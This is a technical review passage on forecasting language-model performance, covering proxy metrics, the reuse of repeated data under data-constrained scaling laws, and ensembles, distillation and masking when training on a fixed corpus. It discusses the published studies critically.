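A model that can't solve a problem may still recognize good steps. Patel and colleagues use this idea in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They give the model a solution written by an expert (a person or a stronger model) and record the probabilities it assigns to each next token, so the model doesn't have to generate anything.

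They calculate ten statistics at every token, such as whether the expert's token is among the model's five most likely choices and how spread out the model's probabilities are. They then average each statistic in eight ways, for instance by giving more weight to rare tokens. This gives 80 numbers, called proxy metrics, for each model and task.

The first test was to rank 18 reasoning models from six families on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming. The researchers trained a linear formula to combine the 80 metrics, using 60% of the models and four of the benchmarks, then ranked all 18 models on the other two. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Ranking by loss on ordinary web text gave 0.36. The best single metric, chosen in the same way, gave 0.54, so most of the advantage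 over loss came from combining several metrics.

This method ranks models, which helps a developer choose between them, but it doesn't predict how many problems a larger model will solve. Its formula also has to be fitted to models whose benchmark results are already known.

The metrics can also help to choose training data. In a test using DataDecide's models, the best metric predicted which of two text collections would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model with more than 85% accuracy, from models trained with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. Matching that accuracy with the small models' benchmark scores took roughly 10,000 times as much compute.

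To forecast accuracy, Patel's team used checkpoints of OLMo 3. They fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps and predicted the scores at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as much compute. The average error over ten tasks was 2.4 points with a proxy metric, 5.9 with loss and 5.5 with compute alone. The average hides large differences between tasks:

| Task | Error with proxy metric, points | With loss | With compute |
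|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |

The proxy metric gave the best forecast on five of the ten tasks. The paper describes it as comparable to the best method on the other five, but it wasn't on OpenBookQA or ARC-Easy.

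This is also an easier problem than forecasting GSM8K with Delphi. All the checkpoints come from one training run of one model, and the ten tasks are ordinary multiple-choice tests, not the hard reasoning benchmarks from the ranking test. Patel's team showed that the metrics on those hard benchmarks follow smooth curves during training, but they haven't shown that the curves can predict when a model will start solving the problems.

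### Using the methods before the outcome is known

Hints and proxy metrics both require worked solutions to the problems. GSM8K comes with them, but for AIME and HLE, van Adrichem and colleagues had frontier models write them. They kept only 176 of HLE's 2,500 questions, partly because they needed a correct solution for each one. The test set may therefore lack the questions that no existing model can answer, which interest forecasters most, unless a human expert writes out the reasoning. Finetuning instead requires examples of the task, which may be scarce for an unusual or dangerous ability.

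The way the team chose which results to feature is a bigger problem. They moved their forecasts for a model family on a benchmark from the main results to an appendix if every model in the family scored zero, or if every model scored above zero. Excluding the cases where every model scored above zero is sensible, because an ordinary scaling law may work there. But excluding the cases where every model scored zero depends on the largest model's score, which a real forecaster wouldn't know.

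The featured results leave out model families that never improve, which removes most of the cases where a hinted law could wrongly predict improvement. Qwen2.5 models scored between 2.1% and 3.2% on the HLE questions at every size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, with no upward trend. The featured results therefore don't show whether a developer who had only the smaller models could use a hinted law to distinguish this case from one in which scores were about to rise.

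The researchers also chose their methods with the large models' results available. They chose the hinted law's shape because it suited data from whole model families, including the models it later forecast. Snell's team compared several versions of their threshold formula on the same four tasks they used to report its accuracy. The forecasts might still have worked without those results, and keeping the large models out of the fit does test the constants. But it doesn't test whether a forecaster would have picked the right formula, or known that logit mixing would suit Delphi better than masking.

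A developer could test that by choosing the hinting method, the teacher and the formula, and publishing a forecast, all before training the large model. Held's team published its forecast of Delphi's loss before training, but the hinted GSM8K forecast came after the 10^23 model existed.

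## What repeated data is worth

A developer who runs out of fresh text has to reuse what there is, and then compute alone no longer predicts the loss.

### How fast training runs are using up text

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It puts the growth of language datasets at 3.7-fold a year. At a constant 20 tokens per parameter, data needs to grow only with the square root of compute, or about 2.2-fold a year. Datasets have presumably grown faster than that partly because of over-training.

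The supply of text is growing more slowly than the amount used in training. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* put the stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens in 2024. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2022, updated 2024) projects that training runs will use the whole stock by about 2028. The stock is expected to hold around 400 trillion tokens by then, enough for a balanced run of 5 × 10^28 FLOPs.

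Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the updated work, estimates that developers could run out of text between 2025 and 2030, depending on how heavily they over-train their models. The original version predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Some languages are already short of text. After filtering, one large web collection contains about 100 million tokens each in Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian.

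### Why the same compute can give different losses

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained two models with 8.7 billion parameters each, one on a single pass through 178 billion different tokens and the other on four passes through 44 billion. By the 6ND rule, each run took about 9.3 × 10^21 FLOPs. The run with repeated text ended with a loss 0.5% higher. The loss was about 2.2 nats by the team's formula, so the difference was about 0.01 nats, or a third of the gap in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla.

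With much more repetition, the difference is no longer small. In some runs with 44 passes, the loss began to rise partway through training. The Chinchilla law can't represent this, because it treats every token as new. Lovelace and colleagues refitted the law to Muennighoff's 29 single-pass runs. It explained 99% of the variation in loss across those runs, but only 80% across the runs with repeated data.

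A forecaster therefore has to split D into U, the number of unique tokens, and R, the number of passes (epochs) after the first. The total is D = U × (1 + R).

### Counting repeated tokens as fewer fresh ones

Muennighoff's team trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on subsets of the C4 web text. Some of the models made as many as 1,500 passes over their data. The team's law keeps the Chinchilla form but replaces D with a smaller number, the effective data:

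effective data = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

The formula assumes that each pass is worth a fixed fraction of the one before, because the model has already learned part of what the text contains. The values of the passes form a geometric series, and the exponential closely approximates its sum. When R is small, the extra passes count almost fully. As R grows, the bracket approaches 1 and the effective data levels off at U × (1 + R*), so repetition can add at most the equivalent of R* copies of the original corpus.

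The team fitted R* to 182 runs and got 15.39. For a corpus of 100 billion tokens, the law gives:

| Passes | Tokens processed (billions) | Effective data (billions) | Average worth of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | |
| 2 | 200 | 197 | 97% |
| 4 | 400 | 373 | 91% |
| 8 | 800 | 662 | 80% |
| 16 | 1,600 | 1,058 | 64% |
| 40 | 4,000 | 1,517 | 36% |
| No limit | No limit | 1,639 | |

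Four passes over the data are worth only 27 billion tokens less than the same amount of fresh data, a difference that adds about 0.003 nats to the loss under the corrected Chinchilla law. The common advice that developers can repeat data up to four times with little effect on the loss comes from this result. Forty passes take ten times as much compute as four but give only about four times as much effective data.

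Four passes don't postpone a shortage for long, though. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year and developers keep to 20 tokens per parameter, they will need four times as much text in less than two years.

The value of R* depends on the training setup. Lovelace's team got 7.8 when it fitted the same formula to its own models, and 23.8 when it used Muennighoff's C4 runs with a refitted Chinchilla law and a different selection of runs. The advice about four passes holds with either value, since four passes over 100 billion tokens are worth 349 billion tokens with the lower one and 382 billion with the higher one. The ceiling changes far more, from about 880 billion to 2.5 trillion tokens. A forecaster can rely on the formula for a few passes without knowing R* well, but not for dozens.

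### A ceiling that falls as models grow

Qin and colleagues argue that R* shouldn't be a constant at all. They trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion fresh tokens from Dolma 3, an open corpus, with as many as 64 passes. Their compute-data law uses Muennighoff's formula for effective data but lets the ceiling depend on the number of parameters, N, and on the unique tokens per parameter, U/N:

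R* = K × (U/N)^ρ × N^σ

For repetition, the fitted values are log K = 10.93, ρ = −0.42 and σ = −0.41. The log has to be natural and N has to be in single parameters, because base 10 or millions of parameters would give ceilings in the thousands or millions. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, a model with 600 million parameters has:

log R* = 10.93 − 0.42 × log(20) − 0.41 × log(600,000,000) = 1.38

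R* = 4.0

For 3 billion parameters, the same calculation gives 2.1. By this law, four passes are worth 3.1 copies of the corpus to the smaller model and 2.6 to the larger one, compared with 3.7 under Muennighoff's law. The figure for 3 billion is an extrapolation, since the largest model in the study was one-fifth that size.

Letting the ceiling vary reduced the typical error on runs left out of the fit from 2.8% with a constant R* to 2.0% with the full formula. The typical error was larger, about 8% of the loss, when the team fitted the law to models with 14 and 30 million parameters and used it to predict models 2 to 20 times larger. That error is many times the 0.5% by which four passes over the data raised the loss of Muennighoff's large model, although the team describes the law as transferring cleanly.

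Qin's team recommends four passes only for models of about 3 billion parameters trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and fewer for larger models or corpora. The recommendation is also approximate. The team aims for 90% of the ceiling, which takes 2.3 × R* extra passes, and with the published constants that comes to nearly six passes for a 3-billion-parameter model.

### Compute-bound, data-bound and model-bound training

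The compute-data law gives three reference losses for any model and corpus. The first is the loss after one pass. The second is the loss after unlimited repetition, when the effective data has reached its ceiling. The third is the loss with unlimited fresh text, when only the size of the model holds it back. Here they are for two models with 20 unique tokens per parameter, calculated from the published constants:

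| | 600 million parameters, 12 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 60 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 2.71 | 2.12 |
| Unlimited repetition | 2.36 | 1.99 |
| Unlimited fresh text | 2.02 | 1.78 |

Suppose the smaller model has a loss of 2.5. Training is compute-bound, because more passes over the same text would still lower the loss. At 2.36 it becomes data-bound, because more passes no longer help but new text could lower the loss towards 2.02. At 2.02 it is model-bound, and only a larger model would help.

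Repetition can lower the loss by 0.35 nats for the smaller model but only 0.13 for the larger one. This is partly because the larger model also has a larger corpus, so it has less to gain from any extra data. The rest of the difference comes from the larger model's lower ceiling on what repetition can add. Repetition removes about 39% of the larger model's loss due to limited data, compared with half for the smaller model.

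### Paraphrasing compared with repetition

A developer can also have another model rewrite the text. Qin's team used a model with 1.7 billion parameters to turn each document into questions and answers, tables and similar formats, up to 16 times. They then trained on the originals and the paraphrases together for one pass and fitted the same law. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, the constants give these ceilings, in copies of the original corpus:

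| Parameters | Repetition | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 11 | 18 |
| 600 million | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 3 billion (extrapolated) | 2.1 | 0.1 |

Paraphrasing was clearly better than repetition for models below about 50 million parameters and clearly worse above about 190 million. The team also recommends paraphrasing for models of up to 600 million parameters when text is very scarce, but their error ranges don't support that at 600 million. At that size, the two methods were too close to separate below about eight tokens per parameter, and repetition was better above that ratio.

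The comparison also leaves out the compute spent writing the paraphrases. Generating one token with a 1.7-billion-parameter model takes about 3.4 × 10^9 FLOPs, while training a 50-million-parameter model on it takes 3 × 10^8. So where paraphrasing works best, writing the text takes about 11 times as much compute as training on it. A developer can reuse the paraphrases for many training runs, which spreads that compute across them.

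These results come from a single paraphrasing model, so they may not apply to others. The paraphraser was larger than every model in the study, and some of the benefit to the small models may have come from the paraphraser's training rather than from the corpus. A stronger paraphraser might also help larger models more. Qin's team cites an earlier study in which a mixture with about 30% rephrased text made training five to ten times faster.

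Muennighoff's team also tried using computer code to make up for a shortage of text. Replacing up to half of the training text with Python didn't lower their models' scores on language tasks. They suggest doubling a corpus by adding code and then training on it four times, which gives eight times as many training tokens as one pass through the original text.

### When more passes make the loss worse

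Training a model on the same text too many times can make it worse at predicting new text, because it starts to memorize the repeated text. Muennighoff's law and Qin's cannot account for this harm, because they treat a repeated token as worth between nothing and one fresh token. Muennighoff's team removed the runs in which repetition did harm before fitting their law.

Lovelace's team instead counts every repeated token as fresh and adds a separate penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, the law is:

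L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × R × N/U

P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of extra passes and the number of parameters per unique token. In a fuller version with four constants, the penalty grows faster than R, roughly as R^1.7.

The next table compares the two approaches for a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens. Lovelace's team fitted the constants in both columns to the same models, and the second column uses the four-constant penalty.

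| Passes | Loss by effective data | Loss with overfitting penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| 2 | 3.55 | 3.55 |
| 4 | 3.32 | 3.30 |
| 8 | 3.17 | 3.21 |
| 16 | 3.08 | 3.41 |

The two laws make similar predictions up to four passes. At 16, the effective-data law predicts the lowest loss in the table, while the penalty law predicts a higher loss than at four. The penalty law fits the runs with repeated data much better. It explained 95% of the variation in loss with one constant and 99% with four, compared with 58% for the effective-data law.

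Most of that difference depends on how the models were trained. With ten times the usual weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's weights small and discourages memorization, effective data explained 95% of the variation. Qin's team tuned weight decay for its runs, which probably helps explain why a law that doesn't account for overfitting described them reasonably well.

The two laws also differ on how to spend extra compute. Muennighoff's law discounts surplus parameters as well as repeated tokens, and the parameters lose value faster, so it implies training smaller models for more passes, while Lovelace's law implies training larger models for fewer. Lovelace's team traced the disagreement to Muennighoff's use of Chinchilla constants from another laboratory's C4 runs. When they refitted the constants, the discount on parameters disappeared and the result changed to larger models and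 fewer passes.

Both teams trained models to test their advice. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOPs, Lovelace's law gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, while Muennighoff's gave 950 million and seven. The larger model's loss was about 0.09 nats lower. But in an earlier test by Muennighoff's team, with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 FLOPs, a model 27% smaller than the Chinchilla choice had the lower loss. That test compared only two models, but it is much closer to the scale at which developers work, and refitting the curve doesn't change its result. The question therefore isn't settled for large models.

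### Measuring a repeated token's value directly

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition without a fitted law. For each model size, they trained models for one pass on different amounts of fresh text. This let them look up how much fresh text gives the same loss as a run with repeated data. For example, if two passes over 1 billion tokens give the same loss as one pass over 1.9 billion, the second pass is worth 0.9 billion fresh tokens, or 90% as much as the same amount of fresh text.

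In their main experiment, with models of 23 to 361 million parameters, a second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. With eight passes, the average repeated token was worth nothing or less in runs with five total training tokens per parameter, and about 65% as much as a fresh token in runs with 300. About a quarter of the repeated runs they could check did worse than a single pass over the same text. No effective-data law can represent that result.

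Chai and Xiong found that repeated tokens are worth more when there are more tokens per parameter, while Qin's team found the opposite. Chai and Xiong attribute the disagreement to inferring the value of repeated tokens from a fitted law. Where the loss curve is nearly flat, an error of a few thousandths in the loss causes a large error in the inferred amount of data. When Chai and Xiong inferred values from a fitted law on their own runs, the trend they had found disappeared.

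Their measurement is more direct, but that may not fully explain why the results conflict. They kept one training recipe throughout, while Qin's team adjusted weight decay. Overfitting is worst when a model has little text per parameter, so a fixed recipe would make repetition look especially bad there. To test this explanation, someone would have to repeat the direct measurement with tuned weight decay. Until then, a forecaster shouldn't assume that R* falls with tokens per parameter.

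Chai and Xiong do support Lovelace's choice of variables, because the extra loss from repetition was almost proportional to R × N/U, the combination used in the one-constant penalty. This also explains why larger models seem to tolerate less repetition when the corpus is fixed. With 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion. When the corpus grew along with the model, the best number of passes barely changed.

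Models with the same N, U and R can still have different losses, depending on how the data is repeated. Chai and Xiong got a much higher loss when they repeated one portion of the corpus several times before moving to the next than when they spread the repeats out. Concentrating the repeats on fewer documents also raised the loss.

### Whether loss still predicts task scores

Two-step forecasts assume that models with the same loss have about the same ability. This assumption could fail with repeated data if a model reached a given loss partly by memorizing, and with paraphrased data because paraphrasing changes the style of the training text. Qin's team tested both possibilities by plotting task results against loss on held-out text. Runs of every size, with either repeated or paraphrased data, fell on one curve.

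This helps forecasters, who could use the same curve relating loss to accuracy whether the developer repeats or paraphrases the data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' results would suggest roughly this for repetition, which doesn't change the mix of text. The result for paraphrasing is more surprising, because even modest changes to the data moved the curve in their experiments.

However, the test was easy. No model had more than 600 million parameters, and the team measured accuracy on five fairly simple tasks, including HellaSwag, OpenBookQA and two reading-comprehension tests. Accuracy was close to chance on harder tasks such as GSM8K and HumanEval, so there the team measured the loss on correct answers, in bits per byte. It is less surprising that held-out loss predicts this loss than that it predicts accuracy. Qin's team concludes that held-out loss is all a forecaster needs to predict ability,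 but it has shown this only for small models on tasks they can already partly do.

Noise could easily explain an apparent counterexample in Lovelace's results. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOPs, the 950-million-parameter model had a lower loss on general text than a 700-million-parameter model trained for ten passes, but it did worse on 19 tasks, averaging 1.40 bits per byte against 1.38. When the team trained another configuration twice, the average over the same 19 tasks was 1.30 the first time and 1.36 the second, while the loss hardly changed.

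The evidence from larger models covers only mild repetition. Muennighoff's team trained models with 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens, using five random seeds for each amount of repetition, and tested them on 19 language tasks. Average scores didn't drop significantly up to about four passes over the data, then began to fall. The loss worsened in much the same pattern. The team didn't compare a heavily repeated run with a fresh-data run with the same loss, and a two-step forecast depends on that comparison.

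## Training with a fixed corpus and unlimited compute

A developer with far more compute than text can change the training recipe as well as make more passes over the text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss can go on a fixed corpus with unlimited compute. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. That much text suits a model with only 10 million parameters, by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

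### Overfitting

The team first tried the usual approach of making more passes over the corpus and using larger models. Both lowered the loss on held-out text at first and then raised it. The best model had 600 million parameters and a loss of 3.75 nats. The 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse, even though the team tuned the learning rate and the number of passes for each size.

The likely cause is overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training text that don't recur in new text. After enough passes, for example, a model might learn that one web page ends with a particular phone number. This lowers its training loss but doesn't help it predict other pages, and it makes predictions worse if another page begins the same way and ends differently. When a model overfits, its training loss usually keeps falling while its held-out loss rises. Kim's team saw this pattern when it added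 passes and when it compared increasingly large models at four passes each.

### Stronger weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if the training text keeps reinforcing it. Patterns found throughout the corpus do this at nearly every step, while a detail from a single page does it once per pass through the data.

At each step, weight decay shrinks a weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight-decay setting, which is usually 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.001, that fraction is 0.01%. Eight passes over the corpus took about 6,400 steps, and the learning rate fell during training, so a weight that got no other updates would end with about 73% of its original value. With a setting of 3.2, it would end with almost none.

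Kim's team searched for the best learning rate, number of passes and weight decay together at each model size:

| Parameters | Passes | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 3.2 |

With these settings, which use up to 32 times the usual weight decay, every increase in model size lowered the loss. But when the team reused the 150-million-parameter model's weight decay for the larger models, the loss no longer fell steadily with size. Lovelace and colleagues similarly found that a weight decay of 1.0 cut the overfitting penalty in their own law by about 70%.

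Strong weight decay also makes the loss fall more slowly for most of the run and then drop quickly near the end, so someone comparing two runs halfway through could easily stop the better one.

The best weight decay depends on the rest of the training setup. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) found that it rises with model size and with the number of passes over the data. Doubling the passes multiplies it by about 1.6. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens and found that a weight decay of 0.3 was best for any number of passes, as long as the batches were small. Small batches make each update noisier, which probably discourages memorization too.

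### Comparing recipes by their limits

Once larger models reliably did better, Kim's team could fit a curve to their losses. With N in billions of parameters, it is:

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

As N grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches 3.43. By this formula, the 1.4-billion-parameter model is within about 0.04 nats of that limit, and doubling its size would roughly halve the gap.

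Researchers normally compare training recipes at equal compute, which makes sense when compute is scarce. Kim's team instead compares the loss each recipe approaches as compute grows, because a recipe with a lower limit must eventually achieve a lower loss. It may still do worse at every compute budget a developer can reach. The usual recipe has no such limit because its loss eventually rises, so the team uses the loss from that recipe's best run.

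| Recipe, with 200 million tokens | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Usual weight decay, best run | 3.75 |
| Tuned weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models, averaged | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings tuned for averaging | 3.27 |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 |

### Ensembles

The last three rows use ensembles, which are groups of models trained separately on the same text. The members differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. To predict a token, the team averaged the members' logits (raw scores) and converted the averages to probabilities.

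Suppose two models are predicting which of two tokens comes next. One gives the right token a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.4, so their losses are 0.22 and 0.92 nats, an average of 0.57. Averaging their logits gives the right token a probability of 0.62, for a loss of 0.48. An ensemble formed this way never has a higher loss than the average of its members' losses, and its loss falls further below that average when the members disagree more.

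In the experiments, an ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Each extra member helped less, and the gap between the ensemble's loss and its own limit shrank roughly as one over the number of members. Very small members were less useful. According to the fitted curve, even an unlimited number of 150-million-parameter models would not reach 3.43.

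Kim's team draws on earlier theory to explain the gain. Several features of a text may each be enough to predict a token, and a single model tends to learn only one of them. Separately trained models may learn different ones, which the ensemble can combine.

A large ensemble does best with members that are individually worse than the best single model. The lower limit of 3.27 came from doubling the number of passes and halving the weight decay, which let each member overfit more. One such model had a loss of 3.71, compared with 3.57 for the best single model of that size, but eight of them together reached 3.32.

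To measure these gains in terms of data, the team fitted a curve to the usual recipe's best losses on 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. The curve predicts that the usual recipe would need about a billion tokens, 5.17 times the 200 million used, to reach a loss of 3.17. That figure depends on an estimated limit, but the team also trained an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models, which the usual recipe would need 3.75 times as much data to match. To match a single regularized model of that size, it would need 2.09 times as much.

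The team expects similar savings on larger corpora because the fitted curves for the different recipes fall at nearly the same rate. But its largest corpus was almost 900 times smaller than Chinchilla's, so the prediction is a long extrapolation.

### The cost in compute and time

The 6ND rule gives the cost of training on the 200 million tokens in different ways:

| Training run | FLOPs | Multiple of compute-optimal |
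|---|---|---|
| 10 million parameters, 1 pass | 1.2 × 10^16 | 1 |
| 600 million parameters, 4 passes (usual recipe) | 2.9 × 10^18 | 240 |
| 1.4 billion parameters, 8 passes | 1.3 × 10^19 | 1,120 |
| Five models of 1.4 billion parameters, 16 passes each | 1.3 × 10^20 | 11,200 |

The last row assumes that the ensemble's members made twice as many passes as the best single model. The table leaves out the many runs needed to find good settings.

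This is a poor use of compute for anyone who can get more text. The FLOPs used to train the 1.4-billion-parameter model could instead train a balanced model with about 335 million parameters on 6.7 billion fresh tokens, which is 33 times as much text.

Comparing limits also doesn't show how to use a finite compute budget. Baron and colleagues therefore fitted a law that includes the number of ensemble members as well as model size and passes over the data. On 100 million tokens, an earlier recipe with fixed weight decay reached its lowest loss, 3.35 nats, at about 10^19 FLOPs, and its fitted law predicted higher losses beyond that. Baron and colleagues reached 3.27 at the same budget and just under 3.20 with ten times the compute. They fitted their laws to smaller runs and tested the resulting recommendations at up to 12 times the compute of those runs.

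Time may be a harder constraint than FLOPs. Small batches work best on repeated data, but they require more training steps, which must run one after another, so adding chips speeds up training only to a limited extent. Min extrapolates that getting nearly all the benefit of repetition for a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens could take over 20 years. A developer with a deadline has to use larger batches and accept a higher loss.

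### Distilling an ensemble into one model

Running an ensemble also takes more compute than running one of its members, because every member has to process every token. Distillation avoids this by training a single model, the student, to imitate a stronger teacher. Kim's team used eight 300-million-parameter models as the teacher and generated text from them without a prompt. They then trained a 300-million-parameter student from scratch on nine parts generated text to one part real text.

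The student reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained directly and 3.32 for the ensemble. It kept 83% of the ensemble's gain at one-eighth of the size. Unlike the paraphrasing that Qin and colleagues tested, distillation adds no information from outside the corpus here, because the teachers were trained only on the same 200 million tokens.

More surprisingly, a student can do better than a single teacher of its own size. With a teacher whose loss was 3.71, a student trained on both the real text and the teacher's output had a loss of 3.44, close to the estimated limit for single models. A student trained only on the teacher's output did worse than the teacher, with a loss of 4.07. One theory is that the first student combines what the teacher learned with what it learns itself, much as an ensemble does.

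The distilled model takes little compute to run, but producing it still takes a lot. Training the eight teachers, generating 10 billion tokens and training the student took about 1.6 × 10^20 FLOPs, assuming 32 passes for each teacher. That is slightly more than it took to train the ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models.

### Task scores

Kim's team chose its recipes by loss and only then tested them on tasks, so it could not have picked recipes that happened to suit the tests. On PIQA, SciQ and ARC-Easy, the best ensemble did 9% better on average than the best model with the usual weight decay. The ensemble scored 66% on PIQA, where guessing gives 50%. It scored 77% on SciQ and 50% on ARC-Easy, where guessing gives about 25%.

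These tests are easy, and small models improve on them early, so the results don't show whether an ensemble would help a model start to solve the harder problems in MMLU or GSM8K. Gains might also be smaller on a test of recalled facts, such as TriviaQA, because more compute can't supply a fact that is missing from the corpus.

Loss also tracked accuracy less closely than the averages suggest. As the team added passes, held-out loss started rising first, and scores on these tasks began to fall only after about twice as many passes. Between those points, a two-step forecast would predict falling accuracy while actual scores were still improving.

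The team tested harder material by continuing to train Llama 3.2, a 3-billion-parameter model from Meta, on mathematical web text. They used 4 billion of the 73 billion tokens available and averaged the model's scores on GSM8K and two other mathematics tests.

| Training on mathematical text | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, original settings | 30.6% |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches | 34.5% |
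| The same, with four passes | 35.8% |
| Ensemble of eight such models | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, one pass with large batches | 39.2% |

The team reports this as a 17.5-fold saving in data. The comparison favors the smaller corpus, though, because the run on 73 billion tokens kept the original large batches. Smaller batches alone raised the score by almost 4 points on the smaller corpus, and they might have helped on the larger one too. Extra weight decay, the most important change when training from scratch, did not help here.

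The saving took surprisingly little extra compute. Eight models making four passes over 4 billion tokens process 128 billion tokens in total, 1.75 times as many as the long run. The team also averaged the eight models' weights to make one ordinary model, which scored 41.3%. Averaging the weights of models trained from scratch gave scores close to chance, perhaps because the weights were too different to combine.

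### Hiding part of the text

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) confirmed that strong weight decay matters. It lowered the loss of a 257-million-parameter model trained on a corpus of 100 million tokens from 3.88 to 3.42. Diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens, had beaten ordinary models on repeated data when both used the usual weight decay, but the two did about equally well with strong weight decay.

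Hiding tokens helped a little even when weight decay was already in use. Xu's team trained ordinary models on each passage twice, once intact and once with up to half of its tokens hidden at random. Having memorized a passage helps a model less when part of it is missing. The method lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317, averaged over five random seeds. The loss of a 72-million-parameter model fell by only 0.006. Xu and colleagues estimate that, for corpora of 200 to 400 million tokens, the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

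The effect of masking on task scores was less clear. The largest gain was 10 points on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, but the model without masking had scored only 45% on it, worse than guessing. The other differences were 2.2 points or less.

The study also revised the formula for how model size and data combine. The Chinchilla law adds a term for each, which implies that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount at every model size. In Xu's runs, larger models benefited more. The team therefore proposed a law called SoftQ, in which U is the number of unique tokens and the other letters are fitted constants:

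L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

Because the two terms are in the same bracket, a model that is too small benefits little from more text. With the published constants, going from 100 to 400 million tokens lowers the loss by 0.26 nats at 72 million parameters and by 0.44 at 1.4 billion. SoftQ's typical error was 0.008 nats, compared with 0.027 for the Chinchilla form. It also fitted Kim's single-model results much better, with an error of 0.008 compared with 0.040.

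### How uncertain the limits are

Kim's limit of 3.43 comes from fitting three constants to only four model sizes, so the fit barely tests whether the curve has the right shape. When the team repeated the fit with different random seeds, the limit moved by at most 0.02 nats. The largest model affects the limit most. By the published formula, an error of 0.01 in its loss would move the limit by nearly 0.02. The team noticed only after most of the experiments were done that this model also had different proportions from the rest, with 16 layers compared with 24 in the 600-million-parameter model.

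The choice of scaling law can matter more than the random seed. Xu's team fitted four laws to the same 20 runs. With 200 million tokens and unlimited model size, their published constants give limits from 2.97 to 3.09 nats, a wider gap than the one between Kim's 3.43 and 3.34. Depending on the law, masking at that corpus size is estimated to help as much as having 1.06 to 1.47 times as much text.

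The joint limit of 3.17 is even less certain, because the team estimated a limit for each size of ensemble member and then fitted another curve to those four estimates. It did not test how much random variation affects the result, and it advises readers to treat all its limits as rough. The advantage of ensembles is better supported than the exact figures, because the team observed it in models it trained.

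An estimated limit on loss applies to one training recipe, and a better recipe can go below it, so none of these numbers is the lowest loss that 200 million tokens allow. Kim's team showed its models the text in the same order on every pass. In Min's experiments on a billion tokens, reshuffling the text for each pass lowered the best loss from 3.01 to 2.98, and further changes to how the model read and stored text lowered it to 2.95.

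## Why equal training compute gives unequal scores across model families

Gopher and Chinchilla came from the same laboratory and used almost the same training compute, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. Scores at equal compute can differ much more between models from different developers. Apple's direct law avoids these differences because it is based on models that all share one recipe. Outsiders who want to forecast a new model's scores usually have to rely on whatever models many different developers have released.

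### A few abilities behind many scores

Ruan and colleagues added an intermediate step between compute and task scores. They collected scores on benchmarks including MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and HumanEval for 77 pretrained models from 21 families. One family is Llama 2, which has versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

Models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others, so the tests overlap in what they measure. The team used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture most of the differences between models. The first sum is roughly an average over all the tests and captured nearly 80% of the variation. The second gives more weight to mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming. Together, the three captured about 97% of the variation.

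The team treats these sums as underlying abilities. Within a family, each ability S rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S = θ × log C + ν

θ is the family's rate of gain and ν sets its starting level. Both differ between families. For the first ability, the line explained more than 90% of the variation within each family. A second formula, shared by all families, converts the abilities into a score on some other task:

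score = 1/(1 + e^(−(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + b)))

The weights w and the constant b depend only on the task. The method therefore assumes that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, and that two models with the same abilities will get the same score whoever trained them.

Ruan's team compares families by estimating how much compute a Llama 2 model would need to match a given model. In an invented example with a single ability, Llama 2 gains 1.0 for every tenfold increase in compute, while another family starts higher but gains only 0.7.

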